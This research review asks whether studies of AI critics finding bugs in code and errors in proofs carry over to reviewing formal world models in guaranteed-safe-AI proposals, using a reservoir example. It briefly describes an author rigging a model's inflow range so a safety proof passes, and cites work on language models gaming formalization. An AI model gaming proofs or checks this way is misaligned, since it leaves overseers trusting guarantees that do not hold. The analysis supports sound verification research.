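# Do results on AI critique of code and mathematics carry over to formal world models?

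## What a formal world model is and what it means to criticise one

A formal world model is a mathematical or executable description of how an environment behaves, including how it responds to an AI system's actions. Engineers write such models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists use them to simulate epidemics and particle collisions. AI safety researchers use the term in a family of proposals where a developer proves, before an AI system acts, that its actions will keep the environment within agreed limits. The developer can only prove this about the model, not about the environment itself, so if the model contains an error, the system may be unsafe even though the proof is correct.

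Human experts have traditionally looked for those errors, but the models may be very large and AI systems may write much of them, so supporters of these proposals want AI to help with the reviewing too. AI systems do find errors in computer programs and mathematical proofs, and nearly all measurements of how often they find errors come from these two fields. It is an open question how far those results carry over to a model of a power grid or a river.

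### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of approaches its name and a common structure. It begins by criticising current practice, in which developers test an AI system on many inputs and ask people to provoke bad behaviour. Such tests can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain.

By their definition, a guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification formally states which outcomes, or what probabilities of outcomes, are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks a proof or computes a bound showing that the specification holds in the world model. The world model should also cover every potential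 future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many effects (an over-approximation).

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system controls the powered gate of a reservoir, and the specification allows overflow with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 a year. This limit is realistic for this literature, since *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) uses the same figure in a sample specification. There, it limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

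The world model of the reservoir contains the water level, the range of possible inflows, the rate at which the open gate releases water, and two probabilities. A severe storm arrives in a given year with probability 0.01. At any given moment the gate is without power with probability 0.001. In the model, a working gate copes with a severe storm, and a gate without power leads to overflow. The model treats storms and power failures as independent, so the two probabilities multiply:

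P(overflow in a year) = 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

That is a tenth of the limit, and the proof passes.

The appendix of the framework paper puts the same structure in symbols. Let A be the set of actions, S the set of states of the world and O the set of observations. A policy π is the AI system's rule for acting: it takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next:

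m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

Here Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them. A set lets the modeller represent what she doesn't know, such as when she knows that the probability of a power failure lies between 0.0005 and 0.001 but has no basis for saying where. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy π and world model m, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). For the reservoir, ψ(π, m) is the yearly probability of overflow, and the system passes if the verifier's result is at most 0.0001.

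Every term in this construction is a mathematical object. The construction does not include the actual reservoir, so computing ψ(π, m) cannot reveal that m describes the reservoir badly.

### Why a correct proof can leave an unsafe system

People who verify cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under software control such as cars and robots, have long worked with this limit. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of a file that contains a model of a bouncing ball. Renaming the file "car" and proving the model safe makes no actual car safer. The text also distinguishes building the model right, so that the controller works safely in it, from building the right model, one that suits all the real behaviour. A verifier can check only whether engineers built the model right.

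*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) acknowledges that any model deviates from the real system to some extent, and addresses this with a monitor, a small program derived from the verified model. While the robot runs, the monitor compares sensor readings and commands with the model and triggers a fail-safe action, such as stopping, when they don't match. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring, together with a trustworthy backup controller for machines that nobody can simply switch off. Monitoring works well when the deviation shows early and a safe fallback exists. It helps less if a reservoir gate jams at the height of a storm, because little can be done by the time the error in the model shows.

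The framework paper gives a simple way to calculate how accurate the model has to be. Suppose a policy provably satisfies its specification over n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the probability we assign to the policy satisfying the specification in the real world should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the reservoir model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong on any given day, the assurance for a year would fall to 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. To keep the chance of a model error over a year below the specification's 1 in 10,000, the daily chance would have to be under about 1 in 3.6 million. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the model's quality, including how thoroughly anyone has searched it for flaws, because no proof supplies it.

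Official documents that argue for verification include the same condition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, responds to the objection in *in response to critiques of guaranteed safe ai*. She grants that the guarantee concerns a model and that no model matches the world perfectly, but argues that the model needs to be sound more than it needs to be precise. For example, a claim that some temperature will stay below 50 can be true and useful even if nobody knows the exact temperature. She also restricts the approach to domains with solid scientific understanding, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not recommend it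 for chatbots. A commenter under the post, who had attended the workshop where the framework took shape, found it "risible" to claim that models can be both sound and informative, and added that monitors would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The point about monitors is much weaker if we read the guarantee as conditional on the model. Whether sound and informative models are feasible is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a good deal between a reservoir and an economy.

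### Levels of world model, and where human experts come in

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the way developers built the system.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator serves as the model.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made, for example in the scientific literature.
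- Level 3: the model is a probabilistic causal model, or a distribution over several, that human domain experts have fully audited. Machine learning may have helped to produce it.
- Level 4: the model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, this time because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

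A developer can mix levels within one system, with strict models of the sensors, say, and looser ones of human behaviour.

Level 3 depends on human audit by definition. If a language model writes the world model as a probabilistic program, the paper places it at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people have audited it. An unchanged program can therefore move up a level because experts have checked it and found nothing wrong. The definition of level 3 does not specify how many flaws such an audit may miss.

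Level 4 would still require the experts. The framework paper points out that a perfect model of physics is not enough, because whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. Physics alone also does not supply the amount of loose timber upstream of a dam.

There is some reason to worry about AI-written formal text in particular. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on specifying and verifying the plans of language-model agents, concludes that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal specifications tends to get the syntax right and the meaning wrong. Verification that relies on such a translation risks false assurance. The finding concerns specifications, but an AI system that drafts a world model from engineering documents is doing much the same kind of translation.

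### The Safeguarded AI programme

*Safeguarded AI*, a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), grew out of these ideas and has a budget of £59 million, according to its programme page. Dalrymple, its first director, planned to build a "gatekeeper", a workflow that would let an autonomous AI system act only within verified limits. In his 2024 thesis, he argued that world models "must be audited by teams of humans" before they can serve as the root of trust for certification, so he asked for a modelling language that people can read. He also planned for AI systems to discuss the components of a model with humans or with each other, which he likened to code review, so this comparison has been part of the programme from the start.

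The programme changed course in November 2025. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency stopped selecting a team for the second phase of its machine-learning work. General-purpose AI had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and he thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA decided to broaden its mathematical toolkit instead. It later also dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, and it now puts cybersecurity first. World models remain part of the work. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes theory teams whose task is to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proof certificates.

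Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and in May 2026 she published a second version of the thesis. *Safeguarded AI* reports that £18 million once meant for machine learning went to the toolkit, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Most relevant here is Ammann's claim that as proof search and verification grow in scale, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans need to understand and audit with care. A small, trusted checker can confirm a proof of any length, whoever or whatever wrote it, so nobody has to trust the prover. But the checker does not check the specs and assumptions that the proof takes as given.

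Ammann wants auditing to let humans build justified confidence in specifications and assumptions, using tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She sets no target for how many hidden assumptions a tool should find. For fields with uncertain causes, such as climate modelling and epidemiology, she expects that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. The programme has not dropped physical systems entirely, and her list of possible applications includes water and wastewater operations.

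### Critics, and four flaws for them to find

A critic is an AI model asked to find flaws in an artifact, such as a program, a proof or a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues already suggest that AI systems could critique proposed specifications and produce cases where two candidate specifications differ. A verifier takes the world model as given and works out what follows from it, while a critic looks for flaws in the world model itself.

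Suppose that the reservoir model, whose proof has passed, suffers from one of these flaws:

- (a) The modeller entered the release rate wrongly, as 900 cubic metres per second where the manufacturer's data sheet has 90. If the real gate cannot carry away the water of a severe storm, every severe storm ends in overflow, and the yearly probability is 0.01, a hundred times the limit.
- (b) Debris jams the gate in 5% of severe storms, and the modeller left debris out. This alone gives 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, five times the limit.
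- (c) Severe storms cut the power 20% of the time, though the model treats storms and power failures as independent. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, twenty times the limit.
- (d) The author chose the range of possible inflows so that the proof would pass. The range stops just below the inflow at which even a working gate fails, and the river sometimes exceeds it. How often it does so is not something the model contains.

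The verifier returns 0.00001 in each case.

Flaw (a) is an error of commission, meaning that something in the artifact is wrong. Flaw (b) is an error of omission, meaning that something is missing from it. Flaw (c) is harder to classify. The figure of 0.001 for power failures may be accurate as an average over all days, because severe storms occur on very few of them. The error can be described either as the multiplication or as the missing link between weather and power lines. Dalrymple and colleagues state that two redundant components that each fail at a rate of at most 1/n have a combined failure rate of at most 1/n² if the failures are independent. Flaw (d) has the form of an error of commission, but its author had a motive and can label the chosen interval "design range" to make it look like any other engineering assumption.

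Recall and the false alarm rate together measure how well a critic does. Recall is the share of a model's flaws that the critic finds. If a model contained all four flaws and a critic reported the release rate, the missing debris and a mistake in the evaporation formula, its recall would be two out of four, or 50%. The evaporation formula is correct, so that complaint is a false alarm, a reported flaw that does not exist. Researchers measure the false alarm rate on artifacts known to be correct. If a critic reports a flaw in 15 of 100 correct models, the rate is 15%. On a model of unknown quality, the count would be unreliable because an unexpected complaint might be a real flaw that everyone else had missed. Both measures are needed because a critic that objected to every line would have perfect recall on errors of commission, but it would be useless because it would also report flaws in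 every correct model.

Both numbers depend on ground truth, which is whatever establishes, independently of the critic, whether a reported flaw is real. Dalrymple uses the phrase for the audited world model itself, once the certification process relies on it, but ground truth for judging a critic has to lie outside the model under review. A reader can check flaw (a) against the data sheet in a minute. If the data sheet is part of the model's stated requirements, the flaw is an internal fault, meaning one that a reader can establish from the documents alone. Flaws (b) and (c) are representational faults, which are mismatches between the model and the river. To confirm the 20% in flaw (c), someone would have to compare power failures with severe storms, but at a probability of 0.01 a year this reservoir has only about one severe storm a century. The evidence would have to come from other dams,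 or from lesser storms and a judgement about how closely they resemble severe ones.

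## How well AI critics find flaws in code and mathematical proofs

To measure a critic's recall, researchers need artifacts whose flaws they already know. They can plant a flaw in a program or run the program and watch it fail, while for proofs they mostly rely on experts who have read them. These methods are much easier to arrange than the century of storm records that checking a world model might require. That is probably one reason the measurements come from code and mathematics.

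### OpenAI's critic study of 2024

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written.

The training needed code with known bugs, so the team paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and to describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the new bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team did not enforce this strictly. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team trained CriticGPT to write critiques like those ranked highly. The contractor's description of the bug served as ground truth. Contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no such description, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

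Raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases for code with ChatGPT's own errors, and in more than 80% for code with planted bugs. The model also caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. McAleese and colleagues think that the reviewers fell behind mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and that some people could surely beat the model.

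The 63% is a preference rate, not recall, and a critique can be preferred for being clearer or more thorough. A human rater had also already noticed each natural error, so the figure is little evidence about errors that people tend to miss.

CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs much more often than the human reviewers did. Models that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list is more likely to include a real bug. The researchers therefore had contractors start from CriticGPT's comments, and the contractors often deleted some and occasionally added others. These human-critic teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did, but still more than humans working without it.

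The team also tested the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and because a critique can persuade its reader as well as inform them.

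Most of the code snippets that McAleese and colleagues used were short, and none required the critic to move between files. Real bugs can be spread over many lines of a large code change, but the study did not cover such bugs.

### Hardware modules with bugs confirmed by simulation

Running the code is a more direct way to confirm that a planted bug exists than relying on a contractor's description of it. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* that code review benchmarks run the code more often. Mahmud (2026) used simulation in *RTLReviewBench* to establish the ground truth for 114 hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits.

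Each design has a specification, a correct module that passes its test simulation, and a buggy module that fails it. The modules are 6 to 134 lines long, with a median of 22. The bug is an AI code generator's mistake in 97 of the designs, and engineers inserted it by hand in the other 17. A critic receives the specification and one of the two modules, and must judge by reading alone whether the module is correct.

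Simulation wrongly marked six of the original 120 pairs as containing a bug. In those pairs, the "buggy" module did the same as the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handles timing. The six pairs had produced half of all the apparent misses, and Mahmud removed them from the main results. Only one of the remaining modules was misjudged by all 12 critics, and in that case the specification turned out not to match the supposedly correct module.

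These are the results for seven of the 12 models:

| Critic | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. In total, the 12 models made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs.

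False alarms matter more when most of the code is correct. Suppose an engineer gives 1,000 modules, 100 of them buggy, to a critic with the error rates of gpt-oss-120b. The critic flags 98 of the buggy modules and 134 of the 900 correct ones, so more than half of its flags are false alarms. A critic with the error rates of Claude Haiku 5.5 would catch nearly as many bugs and raise only 16 false alarms.

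Mahmud read the false rejections and found a few common causes. Some critics misapplied Verilog's rules, such as those for how many bits an expression has. Others required things the specification did not, such as a particular style of reset, or rejected legal code because it used a newer dialect of the language.

#### Real bugs and mutants

Researchers often build such tests from mutants, which are correct modules with one operator or value changed by a mechanical rule. Mahmud had both a real AI-written bug and a mutant for 42 of the designs, and gave both to all 12 critics, for 504 judgements of each kind. The critics missed 28 of the real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of the mutants (1.8%), so testing only with mutants would have underestimated the miss rate on real bugs by about two thirds. Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to catch because they have a single visibly odd symbol, whereas real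 bugs are in code that a model generated to look right. The false alarm rate hardly changed, since the correct modules were the same.

#### Reasoning before the verdict

By default, the critics gave their verdict first and their reason afterwards. In 15 responses, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. Mahmud had the models give their reason first and told them to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step before deciding. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, and two other models gained 11 to 12 points. In a follow-up with these three models, putting the reason first added about 8 points on average without the tracing instruction, while the tracing instruction added nothing when the verdict still came first.

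As accuracy rose, GPT-4.1 rejected far fewer correct modules but missed 8.8% of bugs, up from 1.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini missed 14.0%, up from 2.6%. The more accurate critic may therefore be worse if a missed flaw can flood a valley and a false alarm takes up an hour of an engineer's time.

#### Repeated sampling and explanations

Asking the same critic several times did not help. Mahmud took the majority verdict from five answers by each of three models, with some randomness in how the answers were generated. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 percentage points, because each model mostly repeated its mistakes and gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of the modules. A majority vote among three models from different companies reached 97.4% accuracy, the same as the best single model.

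A critic can also flag a buggy module for the wrong reason. Mahmud had two AI judges from different companies check the explanations for all 1,309 correct detections, with a third judge to break ties. A person then checked every explanation the judges had labelled false. The explanation named the real defect in 94% of cases. When the strongest critics flagged a buggy module, they almost always named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained only 41%. Both judges judged models from their own company more favourably, by up to 9 points.

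The modules in this test are small, and most of the designs come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training. The critics did worse on the newer designs, though those were also longer.

### Proofs that look right

A mathematical proof in ordinary language cannot be tested by running it, as code can, and proof checkers such as Lean accept only proofs in a formal language. Researchers who study AI critics of ordinary-language proofs therefore usually use mathematicians' judgments as ground truth.

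*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 888 AI-written proofs of problems from undergraduate and doctoral courses. Experts with doctoral-level training read each whole proof and separated errors that invalidate the argument from slips that a small correction would fix. The AI critics had to judge whether each proof was valid and explain why. Another AI model compared their reasons with the experts' analysis, and its comparisons matched human comparisons 96.7% of the time.

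The results look almost like the reverse of Mahmud's:

| Critic | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted or rejected for a wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 60.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 65.0% |

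Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only 1 of 114 hardware bugs but accepted half of the flawed proofs here. gpt-oss-120b also became more lenient, rejecting too much on hardware and accepting too much on proofs. So a critic's strictness in one field does not necessarily carry over to another.

Part of the difference comes from how Kong and colleagues chose the proofs. They had a smaller model judge each candidate proof several times and kept the plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. The 888 proofs are therefore harder to judge than a random sample would be, and the miss rates don't represent AI-written proofs in general. They may be closer to the rates for proofs whose author, human or AI, has already removed the obvious errors.

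In the error analysis, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs. Two thirds of them contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, and most of the rest had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. When it rejected valid proofs, it was nearly always too strict about omissions that mathematicians accept by convention.

On 31 problems that the models had to both prove and check, the better provers were also better at rejecting flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78). But skill at proving was only weakly related to how well a model balanced rejecting flawed proofs with accepting valid ones (0.21), because some of the strongest provers also rejected many valid proofs.

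#### Finding the wrong step

Critics do better on less selective material. For *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the first wrong step, if any, in 550 proofs in olympiad algebra and number theory and in university mathematics. The proofs were written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Asked directly, GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a proof was valid in 87–88% of cases. It correctly identified the first wrong step, or that there was none, in 72% of the olympiad problems and 75% of the university ones.

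The team raised the exact scores to 81% and 84.5% by splitting each proof into small transitions, translating suspicious ones into Lean and checking the translations formally. The method also tests whether each translation still expresses the original claim. When the team loosened this test, the olympiad score fell to 71%, slightly below GPT-5.4's score without any formal evidence, apparently because some certified proofs were of the wrong statement.

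#### Grading with and without a reference solution

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and introduced flaws that should cost a certain number of points, producing 48 full-length solutions. Two experts graded each one from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and large differences in grade count more than small ones.

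The experts agreed with each other at 0.76. No AI model reached 0.70 in agreement with the experts, even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model scored 0.53. A grader without a reference has to work out a correct solution as well as judge the one it was given. However, some of the smaller models failed to follow the reference and did better without it. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from only 48 solutions to six problems.

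### Errors in research mathematics

The proofs above are for problems with known solutions. Research papers are a harder test. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same method to both, which allows a comparison.

In one method, an AI model rewrites the proof as a set of modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. The last step is to decide which complaints are serious. The researchers compared this method with simply asking the model to find errors in the original text.

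The team tested both methods on 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, in which experts had labelled every step. When the team pooled eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps. The new method wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps.

For research mathematics, the team collected 100 papers containing 109 errors, each in a lemma or theorem that the authors had later named in a correction. Both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors, again using the small model GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs. The papers are longer than the competition solutions, their mathematics is more specialised, and most of the errors had gone unnoticed before the papers went online, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each factor contributed to the miss rate. The critics also reported several errors per paper that matched no correction, some of which may be real.

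In a third test, the team could count false complaints properly. It used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which two or three mathematicians had found 24 errors. The team left out proofs on which the mathematicians disagreed. With the stronger GPT-5.5, a single run of the new method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its complaints matched an error the mathematicians had found. Direct questioning found 54% of the errors, and its complaints matched about as often.

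Critics have also found errors that nobody had planted or labelled. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied a critic built on frontier models to 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. The critic found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

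The same critic found a mistake in an early version of a paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed it. These cases show that critics reviewing new and difficult work can find errors that matter to experts. They don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many mistakes remain in the papers.

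### Separating the search for errors from the checking

Nie and colleagues built their critic on the idea that it is easier to check a specific suspected error than to find an error in a long text. One part reads the proof as a whole and then in smaller pieces, and lists as many suspected errors as it can. A second part checks whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects the proof if the second part confirms at least one such error.

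They evaluated it with a question that fits the situation of an overworked expert: if a critic may wrongly reject at most 5% of valid proofs, how many flawed ones can it filter out? Let p be the share of valid proofs among the candidates, r the share of flawed proofs that the critic rejects and f the share of valid proofs that it wrongly rejects. For every valid proof that gets through, the expert then has to read this many proofs on average:

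N = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

On problems from the Putnam competition, gpt-oss-120b rejected 38% of flawed proofs when it judged each proof 16 times and the team counted votes. The two-part system raised this to 70%, and to 90% after the team trained the part that checks complaints. If one candidate in 20 is valid and f is 5%, the expert reads about 13 proofs for each valid one with voting, 7 with the two-part system and 3 with the trained version. On research-level problems the gains were smaller, from 36% to 58% and then 62%. The team chose each system's rejection threshold on the same proofs it used for scoring, so results on new proofs could be somewhat lower.

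As in Mahmud's tests, more votes from the same critic soon stopped helping. Nie and colleagues collected up to 64 judgements per proof, and the share of flawed proofs rejected levelled off. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) similarly reports that, on 21 research-level proofs, simpler critics accepted certain invalid proofs in every trial. A stricter step-by-step critic caught the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs. It confirmed 8 of the 11 valid ones and stopped at the other 3 because they relied on unstated conventions.

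Running a critic several times can still help if a single objection is enough to reject a proof. Kong and colleagues trained a critic and accepted a proof only when eight independent passes all approved it. This raised the rejection rate for flawed proofs from 77% to 85% and lowered the acceptance rate for valid proofs from 81% to 79%. But repetition only helps if at least one pass notices the error. On the 16 refereed research proofs, Barkallah and colleagues found that repeating the direct question added almost no recall, and repeating their modular method raised recall only from 66% to 71%.

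### How much the results establish

There is now little doubt that AI critics can find real errors in code and mathematics, including some that competent people and other AI systems have missed. Their recall is much harder to generalize about. Good critics catch nearly all the bugs in hardware modules of a few dozen lines, but miss a quarter or more of the flawed proofs that researchers select for looking convincing. The figures for research papers come partly from a small model, and stronger models may well do better.

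The false alarm rate varies at least as much, depending on the critic, the material and even the order in which the model writes its answer. A developer who wants to rely on a critic would therefore have to measure both rates on the kind of artifact it will check, using flaws like those people actually introduce when writing such artifacts.

In nearly all of these tests, the critic could also compare the artifact with a specification, a problem statement or the rules of mathematics. Mahmud's buggy modules violate a written specification, and Kong's flawed proofs fail to prove a stated theorem. These are internal faults, like the mistyped release rate in the reservoir model. None of the critics had to check whether a specification left out something in the real world, such as debris in a river.

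## The argument for transfer, premise by premise

Dalrymple likened the discussion of a world model's components to code review, and the likeness is easy to see, since in both cases someone reads formal text and looks for mistakes. Written out in full, the inference from results on code and mathematics to world models needs six premises:

1. AI critics find most of the flaws in code and mathematical proofs.
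2. A formal world model is itself code or mathematics.
3. The flaws in world models are of the same kinds as those in code and proofs.
4. These kinds occur in similar proportions.
5. A flaw of a given kind is no harder to find in a world model than in a program or a proof.
6. The author of the world model does not choose its flaws to escape notice.

The conclusion is that AI critics will find most of the flaws in formal world models.

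The first premise holds much better for short hardware modules than for proofs that look convincing. Even if it held everywhere, it would not be enough to establish transfer. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows how two findings can each be well supported without justifying a conclusion that combines them. Suppose that in one study a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant materials, and in another, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a legal research tool. A fifth of the finished memos could still be defective because the tool missed an important case, since neither study measured such omissions.

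Reynolds recommends checking whether two studies match in the object they evaluate, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Mahmud's hardware test and a review of the reservoir model differ in at least the population and the conditions. The hardware critics read short modules, each with a written specification.

### Internal and representational faults

A critic receives the world model, the safety specification, and any requirements and data sheets that the developer says the model must agree with. An internal fault is one that a reader can establish from these documents alone. A representational fault is a mismatch between the model and the part of the world it describes.

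Some internal faults are also mismatches with the world. The mistyped release rate contradicts the data sheet, and it also misdescribes the real gate. Since the documents settle the matter, it makes sense to count such a fault as internal and to call a mismatch representational only if the documents leave it open. The reservoir's four flaws then fall out like this:

| Flaw | Class | What would change the class |
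|---|---|---|
| (a) Release rate of 900 instead of 90 | Internal | Leaving the data sheet out of the documents |
| (b) No debris in the model | Representational | A requirement to cover every cause of failure in the operator's log, with debris in the log |
| (c) Storms and power failures treated as independent | Representational | A record of power failures that shows the link |
| (d) Range of inflows stops too low | Representational | A requirement to cover all recorded inflows, with the records attached |

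An error of omission can therefore be internal if some document calls for the missing item. The author's motive in (d) does not affect how the error is classified. A developer can also turn representational faults into internal ones by supplying more documents, but only where someone has already recorded the relevant fact.

A wrong constant may or may not be an internal fault. If the data sheet correctly gives 90 and the modeller types 900, the fault is internal. But if she copies the 90 correctly and silt has since narrowed the outlet so that the gate releases only 70, the model agrees with every document and is still wrong. Someone has to measure the flow to find the error.

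Simplifications are harder, because the same line can be a fault under one specification and harmless under another. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the right level of detail depends on the safety specification and on how people will use the system. Suppose the reservoir model averages inflow over each day. If the reservoir takes several days to fill, the averaging does no harm to a proof about overflow. Now suppose the operator adds a limit on how far the river below the dam may rise within an hour, to protect people on the banks. A model with daily steps cannot express that limit, and a reader can see this from the documents, so the fault is internal. Whether daily averages were good enough for the overflow proof, however, depends on how quickly real floods arrive.

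The nearest precedent for the distinction between internal and representational faults comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2013) separates doubt about the reasoning from doubt about what people know of the system and its surroundings. It puts every model and axiom that a proof takes as given in the second category, so all four reservoir flaws would belong there, including the typing error. The distinction between internal and representational faults subdivides that category by whether a reader could settle the question without investigating the real system.

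### What follows from a world model being code

The second premise is largely true. A world model written as a probabilistic program, a program whose steps can involve chance, is code.

This is good support for transfer for faults internal to the model. A world model can mix up metres and feet, reverse a sign, or assume in one place that the gate is closed and in another that it is open. Critics of programs and proofs already look for errors like these, and it makes little difference that the variables here represent water.

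The premise does not cover representational faults, because a formal model of a river can be free of formal errors and still misdescribe the river. Rushby gives an extreme example, a computer-checked version of the ontological argument for the existence of God. The proof is formally correct, and he expects most readers to respond by examining its premises closely.

The lack of test results on this point is not evidence against transfer. A critic trained on a lot of text about dams may well raise the issue of debris, and it may be right. But that would depend on what it has learned about dams and how readily it applies that knowledge, and tests on hardware modules and olympiad proofs don't measure either.

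### How the mix of faults changes recall

Evidence on the third and fourth premises is indirect. Some of the most useful comes from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which examined three systems that run across several computers and whose developers had produced machine-checked proofs of correctness. By reading and testing the code, the team found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although the team looked specifically for such bugs during more than eight months of work. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications.

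In one system, the algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers communicated in a way that could deliver a message twice. A user could then see a reply without the request it answered. This is much like a representational fault in a world model, because the proof was about a more reliable network than the one the servers used. Unverified systems, by contrast, have many known bugs in the protocols themselves. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but they suggest that once a machine checks the reasoning, most of the remaining errors are in the assumptions and connections around it.

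A verifier does not remove errors from the reservoir model in the same way, since it accepts the mistyped release rate. But unit checkers and automatic comparison with data sheets could catch that error, and a developer would probably run them before any critic reads the model. The faults left for the critic would then be representational more often than those in ordinary code.

Errors in AI-written formal text overlap in kind with those in world models, but none of the three studies discussed here gives their proportions in models of physical systems. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) analyses programs that language models wrote to solve problems such as planning a trip. For one model, Qwen3, 95% of the errors of meaning were constraints it had defined wrongly, and missing constraints were much rarer. But the problem text stated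 each constraint, so the model only had to translate them, whereas someone modelling a reservoir has no complete list of what can stop a gate. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which covers translations of several statements at once, adds omission to an older list of translation errors and gives the example of a missing axiom that cats are animals. In *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), two experts who analysed 100 machine-written mathematical statements also found missing conditions among the errors.

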